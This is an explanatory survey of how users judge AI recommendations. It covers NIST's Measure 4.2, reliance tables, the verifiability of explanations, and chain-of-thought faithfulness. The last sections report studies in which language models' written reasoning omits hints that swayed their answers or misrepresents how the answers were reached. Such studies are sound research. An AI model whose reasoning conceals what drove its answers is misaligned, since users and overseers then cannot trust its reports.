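# Confirming and supporting AI recommendations, and finding out what users make of them

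## What it means to confirm or support an AI recommendation

An AI recommendation is an output of an AI system that a person may accept, change or reject, such as a diagnosis, a ranking of job applicants, an answer to a question or a piece of code. The person usually has to decide whether to act on it before anyone knows whether it is right. Designers offer help with that decision, such as explanations, written reasoning, links to sources, confidence figures and automatic tests. Organisations that run these systems may also ask users what they think of the output. This raises the questions of whether a given kind of help lets users tell right recommendations from wrong ones, and how much users' opinions reveal about the output.

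Suppose a hospital pharmacist is preparing an antibiotic for a 74-year-old man with weak kidneys. The kidneys clear this drug from the body, so the usual dose would build up in his blood. A dosing program reads his record and recommends 500 milligrams once a day, half the normal amount. She might accept this recommendation for several reasons, only some of which have anything to do with whether the dose is right for him: the program has done well in her hospital, the explanation printed under the figure makes sense to her, she worked out the same dose by hand, or it is late in the day and forty prescriptions are waiting.

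### Confirming and supporting

Confirming a recommendation means providing evidence, independent of the system's own claims, that it is right. Supporting a recommendation means providing material that helps a person judge it, such as reasons, sources or a confidence figure, without settling whether it is right. In ordinary speech the two words are near synonyms, and the difference is noticeable only in awkward cases.

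Suppose the paragraph under the recommended dose explains that the patient's kidney function is about half the normal level, so the dose is half the usual one. This is useful because it gives the pharmacist two claims to check, the laboratory value and the dosing rule. But the same program produced the dose and the paragraph, and if it had misread the laboratory value, it could have written an equally fluent paragraph about the wrong number. So the paragraph supports the dose but does not confirm it. If she checks the paragraph against the laboratory report and the drug's dosing table, and both agree with it, she has confirmed the dose. Her evidence is then the report and the table, though the paragraph helped her work out where to look.

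Suppose the hospital also runs a second program, written by other people, which recalculates every dose from the patient's weight and kidney function, and the two figures match for this prescription. The match gives the pharmacist evidence from outside the dosing program that 500 milligrams is right, but it doesn't explain why. A check confirms only what it tests, so a cruder one that compares each dose with the drug's maximum would pass both 500 and 1,000 milligrams without showing which this patient needs. Even the full recalculation is worthless as confirmation if both programs read the same mistyped weight from the same record, because their agreement would then come from a shared error.

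A link to the hospital's dosing guideline sits at the bottom of the screen. If the user never opens it, the guideline neither confirms nor supports the recommendation, because nothing in it has informed her decision. The link may make her feel better about the dose without supporting it. If she does open it, a general chapter on kidney disease would support the recommendation, while a row giving 500 milligrams once a day for a patient like this one would come close to confirming it. Confirmation and support therefore depend on both what the designers put on the screen and what the user does with it.

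The program's track record supports each of its recommendations but doesn't confirm any of them. Suppose a hospital audit found that 98 of every 100 doses were right. The audit is independent of the program and is a good reason for general confidence in it. But that reason applies equally to every prescription, including the two in 100 that are wrong.

### NIST and Measure 4.2

The pairing of these methods with users' own views comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) divides AI risk management into four functions (Govern, Map, Measure and Manage), each with numbered outcomes. Under Measure 4.2, domain experts and others involved in an AI system's life cycle help establish whether it performs consistently as intended, and the organisation documents the results. Measure 4.2 does not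 mention confirming individual outputs or asking users whether they are satisfied.

Both ideas appear in NIST's *AI RMF Playbook*, a companion resource that lists suggested actions for each outcome. For Measure 4.2, its *Measure* chapter suggests that organisations collect favourable and unfavourable feedback from end users, operators and affected people, and evaluate it in relation to the characteristics of a trustworthy system. They should examine how satisfied end users are with the system's performance and how confident they are in it, including whether they consider the output valid, reliable, explainable and interpretable. They should identify mechanisms to "confirm/support" output such as recommendations, and identify end users' perspectives on that output. They should also count overrides (decisions to set a recommendation aside) and use the results to improve the system. Specialists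 in human factors (the study of how people work with machines) and in impact assessment should help interpret the findings.

NIST writes "confirm/support" with a slash, and the chapter neither defines the two words nor names a particular way to do either. It comes closest in a question that organisations can document their answers to, which asks how far users and affected parties can test the system and give feedback. Either a link under every figure or an independent recalculation of every dose would satisfy the suggestion if it is read literally, but the two would leave the pharmacist in very different positions.

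Organisations do not have to meet Measure 4.2. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page describes the framework as voluntary, and NIST describes the Playbook as neither a checklist nor a full set of steps. Organisations may use as many or as few of its suggestions as apply to them. The text may also change. According to the online edition of NIST's *Executive Summary* of the framework, the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST plans to update the Playbook once it has revised the framework. The suggested actions for Measure 4.2 do not mention any of those subjects, so the substance of those actions may well stay the same.

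### What the system is like and what users believe

The framework defines the four adjectives that NIST wants users to consider, and every definition concerns the system. NIST takes the first two definitions from international standards. Validation means confirming, through objective evidence, that a system fulfils the requirements of a specific intended use. Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. In NIST's own definitions, explainability refers to a representation of the mechanisms that underlie the system's operation, and interpretability refers to the meaning of its output in the context of the system's designed purpose. According to NIST, explainability answers how the system reached a decision, and interpretability answers why it did so and what the decision means to the user.

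A user can be mistaken about any of these. The pharmacist may think the dosing program invalid because its doses for elderly patients are lower than those she learned in training, even though blood tests across the hospital show that the lower doses work. She could also easily overestimate the program's reliability. It might give correct doses for six months, then wrong ones after the laboratory changes its unit for reporting kidney function. She might still call the program reliable because she remembers the six good months.

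She can make a subtler mistake about explainability. A chart on the screen attributes the dose to age, weight and kidney function, so she considers the dose explained, but the designers drew the chart with a separate routine that does not track how the program calculates doses. She can also make a mistake about interpretability. On another prescription, with two doses a day, the program might show "500", which its makers mean as the total for the day. The output seems clear to her, but she takes 500 as the amount for each dose, which doubles the intended total.

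Those examples are made up, but an experiment has found a similar gap. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams of people answered questions with help from two AI systems. The features of an explanation that predicted a correct answer differed from the features that led people to trust it. The result concerns question answering, and pharmacists with a dosing program might do better or worse. Still, it shows that we can't assume an answer is correct because its explanation is persuasive.

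NIST warns in its framework that people often perceive AI systems as more objective than humans, "whether correct or not", and that a transparent system is not necessarily an accurate one. Yet in the section on explainability, it explicitly assumes that perceptions of negative risk come from an inability to make sense of the output. This assumption fits a user who distrusts a sound program because she cannot follow it, but not the user more likely to harm a patient, who easily follows a bad program's output and sees no risk in it.

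The NIST framework separates testing and explaining a system from collecting users' feedback on it. Measure 2.5 covers demonstrating that the system is valid and reliable, and Measure 2.9 covers explaining the model and interpreting its output. Users' feedback comes later, under Measure 4.2, and NIST treats it as additional insight to combine with the results of the earlier measures, so a favourable survey cannot replace a test that was never run.

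It also matters whose beliefs an organisation collects. NIST describes end users as people who use the system for a specific purpose, and they may be anything from AI experts to newcomers to the technology. Domain experts know the field in which the system operates. Affected persons are people for whom the system, or a decision based on its output, has consequences, and they may never see the system. These groups overlap, and the Playbook counts domain experts among the end users. The pharmacist is both a domain expert and an end user, so her view that a dose looks right is some evidence about the dose, because she was in a position to notice an error. Somebody who types his symptoms into a chatbot at home is both an end user and an affected person, and he probably lacks the expertise to spot a bad answer. The man in the hospital bed is only an affected person. He cannot judge the calculation,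 but he can report that he has been dizzy since Tuesday, which the pharmacist's screen may not show.

### Right or wrong, accepted or rejected

Whatever the pharmacist believes about the program, she either accepts its recommendation or doesn't, and the recommendation is either right or wrong, so there are four possible results.

| | User accepts | User rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Recommendation right** | Appropriate | Underreliance |
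| **Recommendation wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate |

Overreliance is accepting a wrong recommendation, and underreliance is rejecting a right one. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) gives a medical example of underreliance, in which a doctor rejects an accurate diagnosis from an AI system and a patient may die as a result. Changing a recommendation counts as rejecting it here. A pharmacist who rejects a wrong dose recommendation avoids overreliance but may still replace it with another wrong dose.

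A decision can fall in a good cell without showing appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, adopts a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. A pharmacist who accepts everything will be in the top left cell whenever the program is right, which may be nearly always, but she isn't telling good advice from bad. To see whether a user can do that, one has to look at both rows over many decisions.

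How often users follow the advice is a poor substitute for the table, because the same rate can go with very different accuracy. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows that if an AI system is right 66.7% of the time and people follow it 66.7% of the time, their joint accuracy can be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%. Suppose a program gets two of three prescriptions right and the pharmacist follows it twice. If she follows the two right doses and corrects the wrong one, all three patients get the right dose. If she follows the wrong dose and one of the right ones, and replaces the other right dose with a mistake of her own, only one patient does.

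Both kinds of error occur in practice. The teams in *AI, Take the Wheel* missed 3.9% of their opportunities to gain from correct advice, and wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started with the right answer. When one of the AI systems agreed with a team's wrong answer, underreliance rose to 64.5%. The teams trusted the system that agreed with them, and people can easily mistake such agreement for confirmation.

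That study defined overreliance more narrowly than the table does, counting only cases where people had begun with the right answer, because accepting advice one already agrees with is hardly reliance. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) likewise defines reliance only over cases in which the person and the system would recommend different things. If the pharmacist had already worked out 500 milligrams, her acceptance belongs in the top left cell but does not show whether she depends on the program. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* also compares the advice with the person's own answer, using three rows for advice that is better, similar or worse, which allows for outcomes that are merely benign.

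A more basic objection is that the grades in the table depend on something people could not have known when they decided. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) calls this outcome-graded reliance and considers it problematic because the verdict on the same behaviour changes with how the case turns out. Its alternative, strategy-graded reliance, counts deference as appropriate when the system's expected performance is better than the person's own. Suppose the pharmacist is right on 90 doses in 100 when she works alone and the program is right on 98. If those averages are all she knows, she should accept every dose the program recommends, and her reliance is appropriate even for the two in a hundred that are wrong.

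That seems a fair judgement of her conduct, and it partly answers what entitles her to accept the figure, because a good track record can be enough. But evidence about the individual dose changes what she should expect. If the second program's recalculation comes out at 250 milligrams, the 98% average is no longer the best estimate for this patient, and she would do better to stop and check. To learn whether a given explanation, source or test leads people to stop at the wrong doses and carry on at the right ones, somebody has to look at outcomes and find out which doses were right.

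## Explanations of how a recommendation was reached

One way to support a recommendation is to explain how the program arrived at it. Suppose a woman who earns £2,400 a month and missed two card payments last year asks her bank for £15,000 to open a bakery. The bank's program, trained on several hundred old applications, recommends turning her down, and a loan officer has to decide whether to agree. If he lends her the money, he will wait years to find out whether she repays it, and if he refuses, he will never find out whether she would have.

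### Four kinds of explanation

A feature attribution divides responsibility for the output among the inputs. A widely used method, SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), uses a formula from game theory for dividing winnings among players who earned them together. It starts from the program's score for a typical applicant, then adds the woman's details one at a time and measures how much each one changes the score. A detail's effect can depend on which details came before it, so SHAP averages each detail's effect over every possible order.

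Suppose the typical applicant scores 70 out of 100 and the woman scores 30, and she differs only in her missed payments and the size of her loan. If the missed payments are counted first, they lower the score from 70 to 50, and the loan then lowers it to 30. If the loan is counted first, it lowers the score to 60, and the missed payments then lower it to 30. The missed payments cost her 20 points in one order and 30 in the other, so their share is the average, 25. The loan's share, worked out the same way, is 15, and the two shares add up to the full 40-point difference. The officer sees a chart with a long bar for the missed payments and a shorter one for the loan.

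The program could instead display similar past cases, such as the three earlier applicants whose figures are closest to hers. Showing whether those three people repaid would give the officer evidence about borrowers like her that doesn't depend on the program's recommendations. If the screen shows only what the program recommended for them, he learns that it treats similar cases alike, but all four recommendations could still be wrong.

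A rule gives conditions that are enough, or nearly enough, to produce the output, such as "reject if the applicant missed a payment in the past year and wants more than £12,000". It usually comes with two figures. Coverage is the share of all applications that meet the conditions, and precision is the share of those for which the program gives this output. A precision of 95% here means that the program rejects 95% of the applicants who meet the conditions, though an officer could easily take it to mean that 95% of them default.

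A counterfactual is a change to the inputs that would alter the output. For example, the program would have recommended approval if the woman had asked for £11,000. This is probably the most useful kind of explanation for her, because she can act on it. It shows the officer where the program's threshold is, but not whether that threshold is sensible.

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, compared all four kinds on a task much like this one. They divided 288 people into six groups to decide on loan applications. One group had no AI, one saw a recommendation with figures for its confidence and accuracy, and the other four saw the same plus one kind of explanation each. The similar cases were shown with the program's own predictions. Everyone practised on eight applications, learning the right answer after each, and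 then decided eight more without feedback. The program was right on five of the second eight.

Cau and Spano expected feature attributions to produce the most accurate decisions, but the results did not support this. Because they were testing several hypotheses, they had set a strict significance threshold of p < .01. Neither attributions (p = .035) nor counterfactuals (p = .015) met it, and direct comparisons between the groups found no significant differences. In the abstract, they nonetheless credit counterfactuals with improving accuracy, which these results do not support. Participants who saw an explanation ranked it second in importance to their decisions, behind the applicant's details and ahead of the recommendation and its accompanying figures.

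### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents what produced the output, and plausible if it makes sense to the person reading it. Suppose the bank's program turned the woman down mainly because of her postcode, but the chart on the screen shows her missed payments as the main reason. The chart is plausible but unfaithful. If the program consists of a hundred decision trees that vote, a printout of every branch each tree followed would be faithful, but too long for the officer to make sense of.

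SHAP and similar methods explain a recommendation after the fact by probing a model that is too complicated to read, so the explanation is an approximation. Some designers avoid this problem by using models simple enough to inspect directly, but *In Search of Verifiability* cites comparisons in which doing so made no significant difference to people's decisions.

An experiment on student support shows how little users can tell from the screen about how a recommendation was reached. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked people to predict which university students would drop out, with help from what looked like an AI system. In the first round, the researchers fixed each recommendation in advance, then found the facts about the student that fitted it and highlighted them in red and green. No model produced the advice, so the highlights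 could not have been faithful to a model's reasoning.

Faithfulness matters a great deal to an auditor who wants to know whether the bank's program uses postcodes, but it is less clear whether it matters to the loan officer deciding on one application. A mathematician may guess an answer and construct a proof afterwards. The proof doesn't describe how she found the answer, but anyone who can follow it knows that the answer is right. *In Search of Verifiability* therefore holds that, for a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness matters less than whether the user can check the answer with it.

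### The argument from verifiability

The paper's standard of success is complementary performance, which means that the person and the program together do better than either would alone. It argues that an explanation contributes to this only as far as it lets the user verify the recommendation. Most explanations do not, and most tasks do not allow easy verification whatever the explanation, so the paper concludes that explanations will rarely produce complementary performance.

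Explanations that let people verify a program's recommendations can improve their decisions even when the program is usually wrong. Suppose someone classifies 80% of images correctly, and she is helped by a program that is right only 10% of the time but whose explanations let her recognise every right answer. She accepts those answers and classifies the other 90% of images herself, so her expected accuracy is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82%. If she could not check the answers, she could only follow the program blindly or ignore it, and her expected accuracy would be at most 80%.

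Whether an explanation lets a person check a recommendation depends on the question as well as the explanation. If a program answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in an encyclopedia article that gives his birthplace, a reader who trusts the encyclopedia can confirm the answer from that sentence alone. Now suppose a program labels a film review positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects. That praise may have led to the label, but further down the reviewer complains about the characters and calls the film terrible. The reader can find this out only by reading the whole review, which the program was supposed to spare her.

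Explanations have improved performance in some experiments but not in others. *In Search of Verifiability* lists a study of questions answered from Wikipedia in which explanations produced complementary performance, meaning that people using the AI did better than either the AI or people alone. In a study of sentiment in reviews, people shown highlights as an explanation also did better than the program or people working alone. But so did people who saw only the recommendation and a confidence figure, and the highlights added no further improvement.

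The best experimental support for the argument comes from *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), which reports five studies with 731 people, who looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI system. Checking a highlighted route is much easier than solving a large maze, which means trying many dead ends. Vasconcelos and colleagues reasoned that people weigh the effort of solving the maze or checking the AI's answer against the risk of simply accepting it, which takes no effort but may lead to an error. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance when it makes checking much easier than solving.

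As predicted, explanations reduced overreliance on hard mazes, where the highlighted route saved more work. On easy mazes, people who saw explanations accepted wrong answers as often as people who saw only the answer. Explanations that took less effort to understand reduced overreliance further. So did a larger payment for correct answers, which suggests that part of the remedy is unrelated to the explanation. In the last study, participants put a higher money value on explanations that were easier to follow and on explanations for harder mazes.

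This also offers a reason why many earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations. When checking an explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, people will often do neither. In one experiment, people answered questions about a passage, and reading the program's explanation took about as much effort as reading the passage. In another, they judged the calories in a photographed meal, and the explanation listed the ingredients, each of which they would also have had to judge.

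We should not expect the same at the bank, where the loan officer has no route to trace. A maze is close to an ideal case, because anybody can recognise a valid route and chance plays no part. Even in a maze, a highlighted route that runs through a wall is certainly bad, but that doesn't rule out a good route elsewhere.

### Where the argument is open to objection

The claim that an explanation helps only by allowing verification is too strong. Suppose a program diagnoses lung cancer from a scan and highlights a mark outside the lung. The doctor still doesn't know whether the patient has cancer, but she knows to disregard this recommendation. *In Search of Verifiability* accepts the example and replies that such cases are rare. Programs often go wrong for believable reasons, as with the film review, and a diagnosis may be right even though the reason is bad. The doctor also has to make the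 diagnosis from scratch, so she saves no time. These are good reasons not to expect much from such explanations, but they don't show that explanations can't improve decisions.

A more serious objection is that users may learn from explanations where a system fails. After a year the loan officer might notice that the program is usually right when the chart shows missed payments as the main reason, and usually wrong when it shows self-employment. The chart would then help him, although he still couldn't verify any single recommendation. *In Search of Verifiability* confines its claim to isolated decisions and grants that faithful explanations may give people a better idea of a system's abilities over time. This is a large concession, because working life consists mostly of repeated decisions.

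As evidence that most explanations do not allow verification, the paper lists 29 tasks from published experiments. In 21 of them, people working with the program did no better than the better of the two alone. In three they did better, but they also did so without the explanation. In the remaining five they did better with the explanation, and these were the only five tasks in which the explanations allowed verification. This remarkably clean split calls for a little caution, because the paper's judgments about which explanations were verifiable were made after the studies' results had appeared. Eighteen of the 29 tasks used feature attributions, so the list is much better evidence about that kind of explanation than about explanations in general.

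Designers could also build explanations that make recommendations easier to check. In the paper's example, a program recommends whichever of three exits has the shortest route and draws only that route. The drawing is little help, because the user would have to find the routes to the other two exits to compare them. If the program drew the shortest route to each exit, she could compare them at a glance. The paper reports no test of this conjecture, though it follows naturally from the maze results.

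In some tasks, users can't verify the AI's answer at all. Two people may hand in identical loan applications, and one may repay while the other defaults, so nothing on the screen could have settled either case. But the paper's evidence that most tasks are like this comes from the tasks researchers chose to study, which include many forecasts about income, crime and debt. Nobody has counted the questions people bring to AI systems, and users can check some of the answers by running code or redoing a sum. Verifiability is also a matter of degree, as the paper says. The loan officer can verify that the missed payments belong to the woman and not to somebody with the same name, even though he can't verify that she would default.

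### Pooled results and the role of feedback

A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 370 effect sizes from 74 studies that compared people and AI working together with each working alone. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two. It did better when people alone outperformed the AI system and worse when the system outperformed people. Explanations from the system did not change these results.

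Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 studies and found that most gave participants no chance to learn. The typical study was a single session of about 30 decisions, with no practice and no outcome feedback (participants were not told the right answer after each decision). Only ten studies included a condition with feedback. Without it, a loan officer could not have discovered that the program was bad at judging the self-employed.

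Berger and colleagues measured results with Hedges' g, which puts experiments with different scoring systems on one scale. It is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores):

g = J × (average of the combination − average of the better party alone) ÷ pooled standard deviation

The factor J corrects for the slight exaggeration of effect sizes in small samples. It is roughly 1 − 3 ÷ (4N − 9) for N participants, or 0.99 for 80 people. If the better party alone averages 75% correct, the combination averages 72% and the standard deviation is 10 points, g is about −0.3. A negative g means that it would have been better to leave the work to the better party alone.

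| Studies | Effect sizes | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, without feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| All, with feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| With explanations, without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| With explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The clearest result is that when people got explanations but never learned the right answers, the person and the AI together reliably did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). This doesn't mean that the explanations made them worse, because g doesn't compare them with the same people working with the AI without explanations.

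The 0.30 is much less certain. It rests on 24 effect sizes from at most ten studies, and its interval includes zero, so the true average could be zero or slightly negative. Berger and colleagues estimate the gap between the two groups at 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. When participants received no explanations, feedback made no clear difference. One would expect this pattern if feedback taught people how to use explanations.

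There could also be other reasons for this result, because none of the 74 studies varied feedback experimentally. Researchers who chose to give feedback may also have tended to pick tasks with clear, learnable patterns, on which people and AI systems would have worked well together anyway. Berger and colleagues adjusted for other known features of the studies and found an effect in the same direction, but they couldn't adjust for differences that nobody recorded. An experiment would settle the matter by giving everyone the same task and explanations and randomly choosing who learns the right answers. Berger and colleagues call for such experiments.

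In three studies where people could be followed from one decision to the next, participants learned to side with the AI system when it performed better, provided that the task offered informative signals. Cau and Spano's participants, who had feedback on eight practice loans, showed no clear gain from explanations afterwards. This is a weak test, because eight loans is very little to learn from and every group had the same practice. Real loan officers would find learning harder, because their feedback arrives years late and covers only the people they lent to.

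### Wrong explanations of right advice

If people can learn from explanations, they can presumably also learn the wrong things from them. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Be Fooled*, tested this with 160 people who had to tell Art Nouveau, Art Deco and Georgian buildings apart. After a short test, participants classified twelve buildings. One group had no help, one received an AI system's answer, and two received the answer with an explanation. The answers were always right, but in one of the two groups with explanations, the text described features of a different style, chosen so that the mistake would not be obvious from a glance at the picture. Everyone then classified six more buildings without help and described each style in writing.

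| Group | Twelve buildings | Six more, without help | Written descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Answer only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Answer and right explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Answer and wrong explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

The harm from wrong explanations was clearest while people still had the system's help. Following every answer would have produced a perfect score, but people given wrong explanations scored 86.0%, significantly below the 92.5% of those given correct ones and about the same as those given none. The wrong explanations evidently led some people to reject correct answers, which is underreliance.

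The abstract of *Don't Be Fooled* also reports lasting damage to people's ability to do the task alone, but the evidence for this is weaker than the abstract suggests. In the final test, the group given wrong explanations scored 63.3% and the group given right ones scored 72.5%. The difference was not statistically significant (p = .085), and Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge that their preregistered hypothesis failed. The group given wrong explanations also scored 11 percentage points higher than in its first test, while people who had no help did slightly worse than in theirs. With 40 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real effect, but so far nobody has shown that one exists.

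The written descriptions are firmer evidence of harm. People who had read wrong explanations could still sort buildings tolerably well, but they described styles such as Art Deco significantly less well than people who had seen only the answers. That might matter little to a tourist, but it would matter to a loan officer who has to explain a refusal to the applicant or train a successor.

### Recent experiments on feature attributions

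An explanation has no effect on people who don't read it. In the student experiment by Spillner and colleagues, 283 people first made their own prediction about each student, then saw the system's advice and made a final choice. Some saw no explanation, and the rest saw feature attributions as highlights, bars or text. In one text or chart, the researchers hid an instruction to pick the wrong answer, and 87% of the participants who faced this test missed it. The researchers later judged the test badly designed because it came with the easiest student in the set, where the system agreed with what everyone already thought. People spent about half as long on their final choice when the system agreed with them. That is a reasonable way to save time, but it means that they pay the least attention to an explanation when they and the system make the same mistake.

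When the system disagreed with them, participants switched to its answer in 48% of the cases where it was right and 34% of those where it was wrong, so they had a limited ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%, about what they would have achieved by always copying the system, which was right 73% of the time.

Text was the most persuasive format, but, worryingly, it did not help people with no experience of AI tell right answers from wrong ones. They switched to the system's answer in 77% of the cases where it was right and 73% of those where it was wrong. This analysis was exploratory and the subgroups were small. The highlights were also tested in the first round of the study, with scripted advice, while the text and bars were tested in a second round, with advice from a real model, so the format was not the only difference.

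Perhaps attributions persuade people so indiscriminately because they make a system seem competent. *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, June 2026) reports an experiment in which 200 people judged whether used cars were worth more than $15,000. About half saw a SHAP chart with each recommendation. The researchers had tampered with some of the inputs so that the system was right only half the time. They counted how often people abandoned a wrong judgement for right advice, and how often they abandoned a right judgement for wrong advice.

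People who found the system more transparent did both more often, and to almost the same degree (standardised effects of 0.174 and 0.173). Matschak and colleagues found that the second figure combined two opposing tendencies, the second of which was stronger. Among people who trusted the system equally and held it equally responsible for the outcome, those who found it more transparent followed wrong advice less often (−0.255). But people who found it more transparent also tended to trust it more and hold it more responsible, and those attitudes were associated with following wrong advice more often (0.428).

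These associations are with how transparent people found the system, which the researchers measured afterwards and did not assign. They did assign the charts, which made the system seem somewhat more transparent but, on this evidence, hardly changed whether people followed right advice (correlation 0.04) or wrong advice (0.11).

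## Written reasoning from language models

A language model can write out reasons for its answer in ordinary sentences, whereas designers have to add a chart or a highlight to other programs' output. Suppose a man asks a chatbot how many tins of paint he needs for his living room. Before answering, the model may write that the walls measure 48 square metres, so two coats must cover 96. A litre covers 12 square metres, so he needs 8 litres and should buy four 2.5-litre tins. Researchers call this chain-of-thought reasoning. It is easy to follow and looks like a record of how the model reached its answer.

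### Reasoning, summaries and later explanations

A large language model (LLM) generates text in small pieces called tokens, and each new token depends on the ones before it. Once the model has written an intermediate result, such as "96 square metres", it can use that figure in the next step, which helps it with problems that take several steps. Developers have trained newer systems, called reasoning models, to write out long stretches of intermediate steps, known as a reasoning trace, before they answer.

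If the man asks afterwards why he needs four tins, the model writes a new explanation with the answer already in its input. That explanation cannot have helped produce the answer, and a different model could have written it. In a commercial product he may also see a summary of the trace, which can leave out the step that went wrong. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic seem to show users summaries rather than the traces.

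Of the reasoning a model writes, only the trace comes before the answer and so can have contributed to it, but even the trace may misrepresent how the model reached the answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, describe reasoning with mistakes that don't affect the answer. For example, a model working out how much paint is needed might write that two coats make 86 square metres, when the correct figure is 96, and still arrive at the correct answer of 8 litres. It would have corrected the error internally without writing the correction down. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that a model can also go on writing reasoning long after it has settled on an answer. In an example from *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a model answers yes to both "Is X > Y?" and "Is Y > X?". A general tendency to answer yes probably explains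 these answers better than the reasons the model gives.

How much a model's written reasoning affects its answer seems to depend on the task. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) plants errors in a model's reasoning to see whether the rest of the text follows them, and links the reasoning's influence to task difficulty. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* reports that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task well. A model can probably double 48 without writing anything down, so any steps it writes are weak evidence of how it got the result.

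### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Researchers often test faithfulness by adding a hint to the prompt. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with the hint, such as a remark that the user believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint evidently caused the change, and faithful reasoning should mention it.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 reasoning models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint in 41,832 runs. The hints influenced the answer in 10,276 cases. In those cases, the worst model's reasoning acknowledged the hint 39.7% of the time and the best model's 89.9%. Earlier researchers reported 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, but those low figures do not hold for reasoning models in general.

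A second comparison matters more to people who never see the trace. Using a keyword search, Young found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the answer texts that followed them. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement, but the answer texts may also leave out most of what the traces contain, including the hint. Either way, someone who read only the answer would usually not learn about the hint.

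These percentages depend on how the cases are classified. Three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The test also covers only the hint that the researcher planted, so reasoning that mentions the hint could still omit something else that influenced the answer.

### Error verifiability

The man buying paint can double 48 himself, regardless of how the model reached its answer. He mainly needs text that helps him tell a right answer from a wrong one, as the highlighted route does for a maze. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, call this quality error verifiability and define it as how well a justification (the reasoning or explanation shown with an answer) lets a rater assess whether the answer is correct.

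How often readers judge answers correctly can be a misleading measure when used alone. Suppose readers see 100 answers, of which 90 are right. Shown only the answers, they accept 60% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones. When a fluent justification is added, they accept 80% and 70%. The number of correct judgments rises from 59 to 75, even though readers accept more of the wrong answers.

| | Right answers accepted (of 90) | Wrong answers accepted (of 10) | Correct judgements (of 100) |
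|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 54 | 5 | 59 |
| With justification | 72 | 7 | 75 |

People made many more correct judgements with the justification, but only because they accepted more answers from a model that is usually right. The justification raised acceptance of right and wrong answers by the same 20 percentage points, so it did not help people tell them apart. If only 50 of the 100 answers had been right, people would have made 55 correct judgements with or without the justification.

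Zhu and colleagues avoid this problem with a score called balanced verifiability. A rater first judges each answer without the justification. The answers then fall into four groups: right answers that the rater accepted, right answers that the rater rejected, wrong answers that the rater accepted and wrong answers that the rater rejected. For each group, one works out the share that a rater judges correctly with the justification in view. The score is the plain average of the four shares:

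v = (v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄) ÷ 4

A rater who accepts everything gets 1 for both groups of right answers and 0 for both groups of wrong ones, so they score 0.5, the same as someone who guesses. This is true no matter how often the model is right.

The raters in most of the study were three small language models, because the researchers could not collect enough human judgements. The researchers compared the models with 19 undergraduates on 40 competition-level mathematics problems and reported high agreement. That description is generous for a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The students judged 83.6% of answers correctly from the answer alone and 80.9% with the justification, so the justification did not help people who could already do the mathematics. The comparison did not cover factual questions, so the scores for those rest entirely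 on the language models' judgement.

Training that greatly improved two models' accuracy left the score roughly unchanged. Across seven models, the most accurate ones tended to have the lowest scores, mainly because raters had more trouble with these models' wrong answers. Zhu and colleagues suggest that training makes wrong answers sound more convincing. That may be so, but a better model also stops making the easy mistakes, and the remaining ones may be harder to catch regardless of wording.

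Changing the writing style did no better. Rewriting justifications as numbered steps, in more formal language or in simpler language lowered the score on school arithmetic for all three models tested, by up to 0.08. Rewriting the least confident answers to sound unsure usually raised the score by less than 0.02. Hedging every answer worked at least as well, because the models' confidence didn't predict errors well enough.

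Two methods did raise the score. For mathematics, a model compared each answer with several other attempts at the same question and wrote any disagreement into the justification, which added 0.024 to 0.083. For factual questions, a much stronger model checked each claim and marked the doubtful ones in the text, which added 0.026 to 0.086. Both methods gave raters information that the original justification lacked. The second method requires a good fact-checker, and someone who has one might prefer to ask it the question directly.

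### Reasoning with planted errors

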